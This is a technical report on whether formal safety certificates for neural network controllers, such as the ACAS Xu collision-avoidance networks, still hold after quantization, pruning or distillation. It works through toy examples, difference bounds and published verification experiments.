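# Do formal safety certificates survive compression, quantization and distillation of neural policies?

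## What does a safety certificate for a neural policy say, and what does compression change?

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses actions. Its input describes the current state of a system, such as the distance and heading of a nearby aircraft, and its output is an action or a score for each available action. Engineers use such networks to control robots, vehicles and drones. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual worries that the networks are hard to interpret and that an adversary can disrupt them with small changes to the input. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A formal safety certificate is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated property on every input in a stated region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs.

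Engineers also shrink these networks before deploying them, because the processor in a drone or a car has little memory and power. They may store the network's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), remove some of its weights or neurons (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a computer for running 8-bit networks. A problem arises when someone proves a property of the trained network, someone else compresses it, and the device runs the result. This report calls the network before compression the original network and the smaller one the derived network. Whether the proof still covers the derived network depends on exactly what was proved.

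### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate ties together the network's weights, the arithmetic in which a machine evaluates them, a region of inputs, and a property of the outputs. Henzinger and colleagues write the claim as a formula that must hold for every input x:

φ(x) ∧ ⟦f⟧(x) = y ⟹ ψ(y)

Here φ picks out the region, ψ is the property and f is the network with its weights. The double brackets stand for an "interpretation", the rule that turns the network into a computation with exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or k-bit integers. A safety claim must specify the interpretation before it can be proved, because a property can hold under one interpretation and fail under another.

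The arithmetic is the part of a safety certificate that is easiest to forget. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines a verification query as a network, an input set and an output set, and does not include the arithmetic. Verifiers are programs that try to prove a property or find an input that breaks it. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), many verifiers still assume exact real numbers, which no chip computes with.

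A certificate proves only part of what makes a policy correct. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat, and for similar reasons full correctness can't be proved for most tasks given to neural networks. A certificate covers a narrower property, such as robustness (small changes to the input do not change the output) or safety (certain bad outputs never occur), so a policy can have a valid certificate and still perform its task badly.

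### A proof on two neurons

Take a toy policy with one input x, the gap to the car ahead, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one output y, the throttle. Between them sit two neurons with the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, 1.2x − 0.2)
h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)
y = 0.65h₁ + 0.4h₂

The property is that the throttle never exceeds 0.7 for any x from 0 to 1. Because x can take infinitely many values, the proof passes the whole interval through the network at once. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes one such verifier and gives the rules. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Applying ReLU to an interval applies it to each end. Multiplying by a positive number scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative number also swaps them.

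With x in [0, 1], 1.2x − 0.2 lies in [−0.2, 1], so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. Similarly, 0.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. The output then lies in [0, 0.65 + 0.2] = [0, 0.85]. This bound is correct, but it can't show that the output stays within the limit, because 0.85 is above it.

The property still holds. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches its maximum only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0, but the interval calculation combines the two maximums as if they could occur together. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this as the general weakness of interval methods, which do not track how the hidden neurons depend on one another. Splitting the region in two and running the calculation on each half solves the problem here. For x in [0, 0.5], h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.26 + 0.2 = 0.46. For x in [0.5, 1], h₂ is exactly 0 and h₁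 is at most 1, so y is at most 0.65. Both bounds are below 0.7, so the property is proved. The margin is the distance between the worst output and the limit, here 0.05.

A second property, used later, is that the throttle never falls below 0.1. It also holds, because cutting the region at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives lower bounds of 0.12, 0.106, 0.104 and 0.26 on the four pieces.

### Sound and complete verifiers

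A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval propagation is sound, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) states this as a theorem. It is sound because each rule yields an interval that contains every value the operation could produce, so the final interval may be too wide but always contains every reachable output. The first pass on the toy network shows that interval propagation is not complete.

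*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for ReLU networks that is both. It writes the network, the input region and the opposite of the property as one system of linear and ReLU constraints, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. If no solution exists, the property holds. When the search stalls, the method picks a ReLU and considers separately the cases where its input is positive and where it is not. The cut at 0.5 in the toy proof was a split of this kind, since the second neuron is on below that point and off above it.

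Case-splitting also makes verification slow. A network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on the hardest instances. They also noted that their program did not guarantee soundness because it used floating-point numbers for speed, although the underlying method is sound.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but verification can still take too long to finish. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds for each query, the verifier that won the 2026 competition left 2,994 undecided, and on one network it left 14% undecided. Even a complete verifier proves nothing if it runs out of time, so when a verifier fails to prove a property of a derived network, the property may be false, the bounds may be too loose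 or the time limit may be too short. Only a counterexample shows that compression broke the property. The competition's scoring treats a wrong answer as much worse than a timeout, giving 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer.

### Certificates that rest on sampling

Some methods called certification offer a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the majority answer. The vote count is then used to compute a radius around the input within which the majority answer will not change, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. This certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to a single run of the network. Marzari and colleagues note that the early methods of this kind depend on restrictive assumptions about the noise or apply mainly to classification.

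Sampling is faster than exact verification. In one comparison on VCAS, a small collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every unsafe input, while a sampling method mapped about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. That may be good enough for debugging a policy, but it is a weaker claim about safety because the remaining error could include the inputs that lead to an accident.

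### ACAS Xu

Much of the evidence about certified policies comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed its logic offline as a table that holds, for each encounter, a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Even after heavy thinning, the table had 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics can hold perhaps 120 megabytes.

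Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. It was fifty times slower than a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). In the version that became the standard benchmark, each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

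Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property φ₃ concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, relative headings of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. It requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, so that the output is a turn. Reluplex proved φ₃ on all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total. The 2026 competition still used the ten properties, as 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each.

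φ₃ is an open-loop property: it concerns a single run of the network, from one input to one output. A closed-loop property concerns the network together with the aircraft it steers over many steps, such as never colliding. The gap between the two is wide. In the region of φ₃ the aircraft approach each other at 1,900 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart, and a turn of 3 degrees per second will hardly help. Whether the earlier advisories would have kept them out of that position is a closed-loop question, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, who took it up, found collisions. Marzari and colleagues make the same point about policies in general: one that is robust at every single step can still reach an unsafe state as small errors add up.

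### What each kind of compression changes

**Quantization** replaces the network's numbers with numbers that use few bits, by scaling, rounding and clamping them. If the toy policy must run on a chip whose weights are 4-bit integers from −8 to 7, in units of one quarter, we multiply every weight by 4 and round, so 1.2 becomes 5, −1 becomes −4, 0.65 becomes 3 and 0.4 becomes 2. A weight of 2.3 would round to 9 and be clamped to 7. Multiplying quarters by quarters gives sixteenths, so the two constants, −0.2 and 0.5, become −3 and 8 sixteenths.

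At x = 1, which the chip stores as 4, the first neuron of the derived network computes 5 × 4 − 3 = 17 sixteenths. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 4 quarters, or 1.0. The second neuron computes −4 × 4 + 8 = −8, which ReLU clamps to 0. The output is 3 × 4 = 12 sixteenths, or 0.75, which exceeds the limit of 0.7, so x = 1 is a counterexample. Henzinger and colleagues define each layer of a quantized network by the same steps of multiplying and adding, shifting and rounding down, and clamping.

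The old proof contains no mistake, but two of its four parts, the weights and the arithmetic, have changed. Together, these changes moved the output at x = 1 by 0.10, which is twice the margin. The other two parts, the input range and the output limit, are worded as before but now mean something different. The chip can represent only five of the inputs between 0 and 1. Its outputs are multiples of 0.25, so "at most 0.7" now means "at most 0.5".

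The quantization described so far happens after training, when an engineer rounds a finished network. A network can also be quantized during training. The training program then runs the rounded network at each step, measures its error, and adjusts a set of full-precision weights kept in the background. If it penalized the overshoot at x = 1, it might move the background weight from 0.65 to 0.6, which rounds to 2 quarters instead of 3, and the output there would drop to 0.5. Rounding after training leaves a finished original to compare with the rounded network, and that original may already have a certificate. When rounding is part of training, nobody intends to deploy or verify the background weights, so the natural thing to certify is the quantized network itself.

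**Pruning** sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons, and on its own changes nothing else. A common rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. In the toy policy, that removes the 0.4, so the second neuron has no effect and y = 0.65h₁. The upper limit of 0.7 still holds because the removed term was never negative, so removing it can only lower the output. The lower limit of 0.1 fails because the throttle is now 0 at x = 0. Whether a property still holds after pruning depends on whether the removed terms raised or lowered the output.

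Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, which changes the remaining weights too. Julian and colleagues tried this on their single large network, removing 2% of the connections at a time and retraining after each cut. With 60% removed, the share of states with a changed advisory had doubled. A weight in an early layer affects every later layer, so the changes were scattered over the whole range of encounters, and no part of the input region could be assumed unaffected.

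**Distillation** trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A student with one neuron, fitted by least squares to the toy policy's outputs at five points, computes y = max(0, 0.476x + 0.108). All its weights are new, and it has a different number of neurons. The arithmetic, the region and the property can stay the same, but no line of the old proof applies, because the quantities in it don't exist in the student. This student does meet both limits, but showing that takes a new proof, in this case a single interval pass that bounds its output within [0.108, 0.584]. The outputs of all four networks are as follows.

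| x | Original | Quantized | Pruned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.108 |
| 0.25 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.260 | 0.346 |
| 0.75 | 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.75 | 0.650 | 0.584 |

It would be wrong to read a ranking into this. With other weights, or a finer grid than quarters, the outcome could be reversed.

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate lookup tables, much as a distilled student is trained to imitate its teacher. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. A low average error can therefore hide a high error in the states that matter.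 The comparison may overstate the loss, because the networks may have come from a different version of the logic. Each of these five tables holds nearly 90 million states, while the one that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in all.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables. φ₃ held on all of them, but several properties that Katz and colleagues had proved on networks failed. Some of the failures were on tables whose matching networks the proofs didn't cover. For example, Katz and colleagues proved the fifth property, that a nearby intruder approaching from the left leads to a strong right turn, only for the network whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The property also holds on the matching table, but fails on the tables for a previous weak right or strong right.

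To run these checks, they converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests that returns the same advisory as the table for every entry. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for a table. Any property of a table's advisories therefore holds for its diagram without a new proof, but properties of the scores don't carry over because the diagram leaves the scores out.

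## When does a proof about one network hold for another?

Compressed networks rarely match their originals as exactly as the decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues match the tables. A proof about the original can still hold for the compressed network if the two networks' outputs stay close enough on every input in the region the proof covers. How close depends on the safety margin in the original proof.

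### The transfer rule

Let f be the original network, in the arithmetic the proof assumed, and g the derived network as the device computes it. Suppose somebody has proved that no output of g ever differs from the matching output of f by more than τ:

|fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ τ for every output i and every x in the region

This is a difference bound. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, made proving such bounds a verification problem in its own right.

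The first case is a property that limits a single output, such as "the throttle never exceeds c". If the original network's output never exceeds c − s, the derived network's output never exceeds c − s + τ, so the property also holds for the derived network as long as the margin s is at least τ.

A choice of action needs twice as much. Suppose the policy picks the action with the highest score, and the proof shows that action a beats every other action b by at least m. Compression may have lowered the score of a by τ and raised the score of b by τ. Then

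g_a(x) − g_b(x) ≥ (f_a(x) − τ) − (f_b(x) + τ) ≥ m − 2τ

If m is greater than 2τ, action a still has the highest score everywhere in the region. ACAS Xu picks the action with the lowest score, so the same calculation works with the signs reversed.

Suppose the proved margin is 1.0. If τ = 0.3, the derived network keeps a margin of at least 0.4, so it makes the same choice as the original. If τ = 0.6, the guaranteed margin is −0.2, so the original proof no longer rules out a different choice. The derived network may still make the right choice everywhere, but proving this requires a smaller τ, a larger proved margin or a new proof.

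The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, where the two scores move in opposite directions. If compression raised every score by 0.6, τ would be 0.6 but no margin would change. The rule also ignores the direction of the change. Pruning the toy policy removed a term between 0 and 0.2, so τ is 0.2, four times the margin of 0.05 below the upper limit. The rule therefore can't show that the pruned network respects the limit, although it does. A bound that keeps the sign, with g − f between −0.2 and 0, can show this because it means pruning can only lower the output.

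One difference bound works for every property already proved on the same region, whereas re-verification needs a new proof for each. But finding the bound can take a lot of computation. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is, in the worst case, as hard as verifying a single network.

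### From the pruned network to the original

The distance between f and g is the same in both directions, so a proof about either network can be transferred to the other. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) verify networks on Ising machines, special hardware that searches over large numbers of two-state "spins". Because spins are scarce and a pruned network needs fewer of them, they propose verifying the pruned network and transferring the result to the original.

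Their theorem covers a test input with a known correct class and every input within a distance ε of it. If a verifier shows that the pruned network's worst margin in this neighbourhood lies between L and U, then the original's worst margin lies between L − 2τ and U + 2τ. The original is therefore robust there if L is above 2τ, and not robust if U is at or below −2τ. Otherwise, these bounds don't settle whether it is robust.

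Counting the results over a test set gives limits on the original's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and robustly. If 80 of 100 images have L above 2τ and 5 have U at or below −2τ, the other 15 are undecided and the certified accuracy is between 80% and 95%. Li and colleagues tested their solver but ran no experiment on the transfer, so it isn't known how many images would typically be undecided.

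The theorem transfers failures as well as proofs. For a newly compressed network, though, it is easier to transfer a failure without τ, by running the compressed network once on the original's counterexample and checking the output.

### Why test results do not supply τ

Engineers normally judge a compressed network by its accuracy on test data, but Paulsen and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. Equal accuracy isn't even good evidence that the compressed and original networks agree, because they can make mistakes on different inputs.

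*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) measured how often decisions change when engineers convert image classifiers to 8-bit integers. Among conversions that kept accuracy to within one percentage point, between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions changed on a test set of 7,854 images. Two conversions of the same model by the same recipe disagreed about as often when they differed only in which 256 sample inputs the converter used to set its scales. Language models behave similarly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which compressed models matched the original's overall accuracy but changed many individual answers.

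Perfect agreement on the test data is not enough either. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a digit classifier whose 32-bit and 16-bit versions gave matching predictions on each of 10,000 test images. A fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs in search of unusual behaviour, then searched for small changes to those images that would make the two versions disagree. It succeeded for 70% of the images it tried. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) introduced DFLARE, a tool that favours alterations that widen the gap between the two networks' outputs. It doesn't need gradients, which are often unavailable for networks with integer weights.

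Tests like these give a lower bound on τ. If the outputs differ by 0.3 on one input, τ is at least 0.3, and further testing can only raise that bound. The transfer rule requires an upper bound that also covers untested inputs. The lower bound is still worth measuring, because once it reaches half the proved margin, the rule can't succeed and there is no point in computing τ.

### How a small change in the weights grows

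It might seem that τ should follow directly from the compression method. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and half a step is a known number. But every layer passes its error on to the next, which may magnify it. Li and colleagues give a formula that adds this up for a network with L layers:

τ ≤ the sum over layers l of ‖ΔW_l‖ · H_{l−1} · ‖W′_{l+1}‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖

Here ΔW_l is the change in the weights of layer l, and H_{l−1} is the largest value that can enter that layer. Their product bounds the error the layer introduces. The remaining factors, which use the derived network's weights W′, bound how much the later layers can magnify that error. The norm ‖W‖ of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) similarly adds up layer errors to bound how far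 pruning can move a controller's action.

The magnifying factors form a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that computing the exact figure is NP-hard, so people often multiply the layers' sizes together instead. The result is always a valid limit, but it can be far too high. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an example with two neurons:

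y = max(0, 1000x)
z = max(0, −1000y)

The product is 1,000,000, but the true figure is 0 because y is never negative and so z is always 0. The paper cites earlier measurements in which the product was too high by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. The gap was smaller in its own test on a small digit classifier, where the product was 26.78 and a much slower method gave 17.88.

Depth makes the problem worse. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote a standard bound for fully connected networks. For inputs between −1 and 1, it limits the output change to

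(W + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) × the largest change in any weight

where W is the number of neurons in the widest layer and R is a limit on the layers' sizes. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights and is 50 neurons wide. If R were 2, a modest value, the multiplier would be about 8 million. Rounding each weight by up to 0.004 would then give τ ≈ 32,000, which is a correct limit and no use at all.

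Such bounds also depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the network uses. When we prune the weight 0.4 from the toy policy, the layer formula gives τ ≤ 0.4, although the true difference is at most 0.2. If we first multiply everything going into the first neuron by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, the network computes the same function and pruning changes it by the same amount, but the formula gives τ ≤ 40.

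Gonon and colleagues found a bound without this defect. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input or a constant to an output, then adds up how much these products change from one network to the other. For the toy policy, the total is 0.6 both before and after the rescaling. The bound holds whenever no weight changes sign, which is true of pruning and ordinary rounding. But 0.6 is still three times the true difference. A verifier usually has to analyze both networks over the actual input region to get a τ small enough to be useful, as the programs in a later section do.

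### What each kind of property needs

Slack is the amount by which the original network does better than a property requires. The table gives the slack that is enough for a property to still hold when the two networks differ by τ.

| Property | Example | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an output | The throttle never exceeds 0.7 | τ |
| Choice of action | φ₃: "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score | More than 2τ |
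| Robustness around a point | Every image within ε of this one gets the same class | More than 2τ across the neighbourhood |
| Fairness of a score | Two applicants who differ only in sex get scores at most d apart | 2τ |
| Monotonicity | A wider gap to the car ahead never means less throttle | No amount of τ-slack is available |
| Closed-loop safety | The aircraft never collide | Depends on the system and the number of steps |

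*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends comparing numerical outputs when the output is a quantity, and comparing the top-ranked class when the network classifies. These are the criteria in the first two rows, and networks with close numerical outputs can still disagree on the top-ranked class. For example, if one network scores left and right at 1.00 and 0.99, and the other scores them at 0.99 and 1.00, no score differs by more than 0.01, but the two policies turn in opposite directions.

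A robustness guarantee around a point concerns the policy's choice of action on a small region, so τ only has to hold on that region, where it is often smaller. Some robustness guarantees use a Lipschitz bound instead of searching the neighbourhood, and pruning affects these differently. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting weights to zero never worsens one such guarantee for policies, because removing weights cannot raise the bound. The theorem concerns the policy's sensitivity to disturbances, and a network with every weight set to zero would be completely insensitive to them but would fly the aircraft very badly. The paper counts any performance lost to pruning as a separate term.

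Fairness and monotonicity compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. For a fairness limit on scores, each score can move by τ, so the gap between them can grow by up to 2τ. Monotonicity is harder because it also covers pairs of nearly identical inputs, where the original's outputs are nearly identical too, leaving no margin for error. For example, f(x) = x always rises, but g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which never differs from it by more than 0.01, falls steeply in many places. Transferring a proof of monotonicity would require a bound on the difference between the networks' slopes.

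In a closed loop, a small difference in one action changes the next input. Suppose a derived policy drives a car 0.1 metres per second faster than the original. After a minute, the car is 6 metres ahead of its position in the proof, and it may have left the region where τ was proved. A closed-loop property therefore also needs a limit on how much the system itself magnifies or dampens these differences.

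### Properties proved with no slack

A verifier usually reports only whether a property holds. The Reluplex proof of φ₃, for example, did not establish how far the score for "clear of conflict" stays above the lowest score. Without that margin, a difference bound can't transfer the certificate to another network, however small τ is. Whoever certifies the original network can solve this by proving that some turn scores lower than "clear of conflict" by at least a stated amount. They can do so before anyone has decided how to compress the network.

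Even very mild compression can make a proven property false. The toy policy's throttle peaks at exactly 0.65, so it satisfies the property "never above 0.65". Changing one weight from 0.65 to 0.651 makes the policy violate that property.

For some properties no such remedy exists. Suppose a policy turns left on some inputs in a connected region and right on others. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so somewhere in the region two scores must tie, where the margin is zero. So no difference bound above zero can prove that a derived network chooses the same action as the original throughout the region. Teuber and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. Tracking the difference between two networks let them prove much faster that the outputs stay close, but did not help them prove that the networks always pick the same class.

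One proposal is to require agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the top class has a confidence of at least δ, its score leads every other score by at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)). At δ = 0.9 that lead is about 2.2, so the derived network is guaranteed to choose the same class if each of its scores is within τ of the original's and τ is below 1.1. At δ = 0.99 the lead is about 4.6, so τ can be anything below 2.3. At δ = 0.5 the guaranteed lead is zero, so no positive τ guarantees agreement.

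The guarantee then excludes every input on which the original network was less confident than δ. How much this matters depends on which actions are nearly tied. Disagreement between the two networks may be harmless if the near-tie is between a weak and a strong left turn, but agreement matters much more if it is between left and right with another aircraft straight ahead.

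## Does a certificate survive quantization?

The transfer rule guarantees that a certificate survives when the margin is large enough, but it doesn't show how many survive when an engineer rounds a network without checking the margin. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) were the first to count them. They verified a classifier in exact real arithmetic, rounded it to five bit widths, and checked each rounded version with a solver that models the integer arithmetic bit by bit. At 6 bits, more than a quarter of the certificates were false for the rounded network. At 9 and 10 bits, all but one of 223 held. They also found that adding a bit can break a property that held at the lower bit width.

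### How an extra bit can break a property

With one fractional bit, a chip can store only multiples of 0.5, so it rounds 0.3125 to 0.5. With two, it can store multiples of 0.25 and rounds 0.3125 to 0.25. With three, it can store multiples of 0.125, and 0.3125 lies exactly halfway between 0.25 and 0.375, so rounding ties up gives 0.375. A property that requires the stored value to be at most 0.3 therefore holds with two fractional bits but fails with one and with three.

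Each extra bit halves the largest possible rounding error, but the error can still change sign. Here the error is about +0.19, then −0.06, then +0.06. Whether a property with a small margin holds can depend entirely on that sign.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network in which the same thing happens to robustness. The network has one input and two outputs, and it predicts the class with the larger output. The lower output copies the input, and the upper output is a constant computed in the steps below. After each multiplication, the chip drops the part of the result it has no bits to store.

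| Step | Real numbers, or 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Every weight in this network is a multiple of 1/2, so all three bit widths store the weights exactly and differ only in the arithmetic. With one fractional bit, the first product is too small, which makes the result of the subtraction too large. With two fractional bits, the first product is stored exactly and only the second loses precision, so the final value is too low.

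For inputs within 1 of 3/2, the lower output can reach 5/2. In real arithmetic the upper output is 3, so the network always chooses the upper class and is robust there. It is also robust there with one or three fractional bits. With two, the upper output is only 2, so the input 5/2 is a counterexample.

Around the input 9/2, the pattern is reversed. The lower class should win for every input within 2, from 5/2 upwards. With two fractional bits it does, because the upper output is 2, which is always smaller. The upper output is 4 with one fractional bit and 3 with three. Both exceed 5/2, so robustness fails at both widths. The counterexamples also differ, since 7/2 breaks the property with one fractional bit but not with three. A proof at one bit width therefore doesn't cover any other width, including a more precise one.

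### How many certificates were lost

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier had 890 neurons: 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32, and ten outputs. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it in floating point, then rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked whether small changes to the pixels of 300 test images could change the predicted digit. Each pixel could move by one grey level out of 256 for the first 200 images, and by two for the other 100.

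Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, checked the original network in real arithmetic, and the bit-exact solver checked each quantized one. At least one check ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with an answer at every width. The original network was robust on 223 of these (91.4%). The table shows what happened to those 223 certificates and to the 21 images on which the original was not robust. The counts and the share of certificates lost are calculated from the paper's percentages of all 244 images.

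| Bits | Accuracy | Robust before, attackable after (share of all images) | Share of certificates lost | Attackable before, robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% (61 images) | 27.4% | 8 images |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% (16) | 7.2% | 4 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% (7) | 3.1% | 1 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% | 1 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% (1) | 0.4% | 1 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed most of the damage at 6 bits. The original network classified 94.7% of these images correctly, and the 6-bit network only 73.4%. The paper's totals imply that a misclassified image counts as attackable. If so, at least 52 of the 61 lost certificates are for images that the 6-bit network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

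The loss at 10 bits is much harder to notice. The 10-bit network was slightly more accurate than the original, yet one certificate was false. Another image changed from attackable to robust, so both networks were robust on 223 images. Comparing only the certified accuracy before and after would have shown no change.

One loss in 223 is also too few to give a reliable rate. It is consistent with a true rate between about 0.01% and 2.5%, and it comes from a single small network. The 56 images that dropped out as undecided may matter too. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that a quantized network is hardest to verify when the allowed change is close to the largest one it can withstand. The undecided images may therefore be the ones with thin margins, whose certificates were most at risk.

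### What happens to counterexamples

Quantization can also repair a failure, as the last column of the table shows. Of the 21 images on which the original was attackable, 8 became robust at 6 bits and 4 at 7 bits. These gains are as accidental as the losses. Giacobbe and colleagues found images that were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10.

A quantized network may also withstand the original network's counterexamples and still have others of its own. Of the attacks that worked on the original network, 6% failed on the 7-bit network and 20% failed on the 10-bit one, which is the closest to the original. The paper attributes the higher failure rate to the 10-bit network's greater precision, which requires attacks to be more precisely targeted.

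The same caution applies to comparisons that reuse attacks. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked 100 colour photographs and found that an 8-bit network withstood the attacks slightly better than its full-precision original. But they had designed the attacks against the original, and they note that an attacker who accounted for quantization could do more damage.

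Attacking the quantized network directly works better but still misses some vulnerable images. Giacobbe and colleagues searched for damaging changes by following the network's gradients. The search succeeded on every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits, so a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness when the network has fewer bits.

### A fairness limit that moved with the bit width

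Properties other than robustness also depend on the number of bits. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict a student's mathematics score, from 0 to 100, using the student's sex, parents' education and lunch plan, and whether the student took a preparation course. They then computed the largest possible gap between the predictions for two students who differ only in sex. The solver covers every such pair, so this maximum is proved.

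| Bits | Average test error | Largest gap between two such students |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 points |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The test error barely changes with bit width and is lowest at 7 bits. An engineer who chose the bit width by test error would pick 7 bits and get a wider gap than at 8, 9 or 10. A certificate that the gap never exceeds 15 points would be true at 10 bits but false at 6, 7 and 8.

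The gap grew by 7 points when the network went from 10 bits to 6. It can grow by at most 2τ, so the two networks' predictions differ by at least 3.5 points for at least one student. The paper doesn't give the gap for a real-valued version, so the experiment shows the effect of using fewer bits but not the effect of quantizing the real-valued network in the first place.

### What later measurements add

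*QVIP* tested three kinds of MNIST classifier, each quantized during training to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. All twelve networks had an accuracy between 96.8% and 97.6%, but their robustness varied much more. The smallest kind could withstand an average change of 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, although its accuracy rose only from 96.80% to 97.08%. These averages cover only the images on which the computation finished, 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 of 100 at 6 bits, so the two sets of images may differ.

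Each of these networks was trained separately, so there was no original certificate to lose. The result matters for choosing a bit width because training can restore the accuracy lost to coarse rounding without restoring the robustness. *QVIP*'s finding that more bits bring more robustness is consistent with the irregular results of 2020, although the paper contrasts the two. In the 2020 experiment, individual images behaved irregularly, but the share of robust images never fell as the number of bits grew, going from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and 10. The irregularity matters for certificates because each one covers an individual region.

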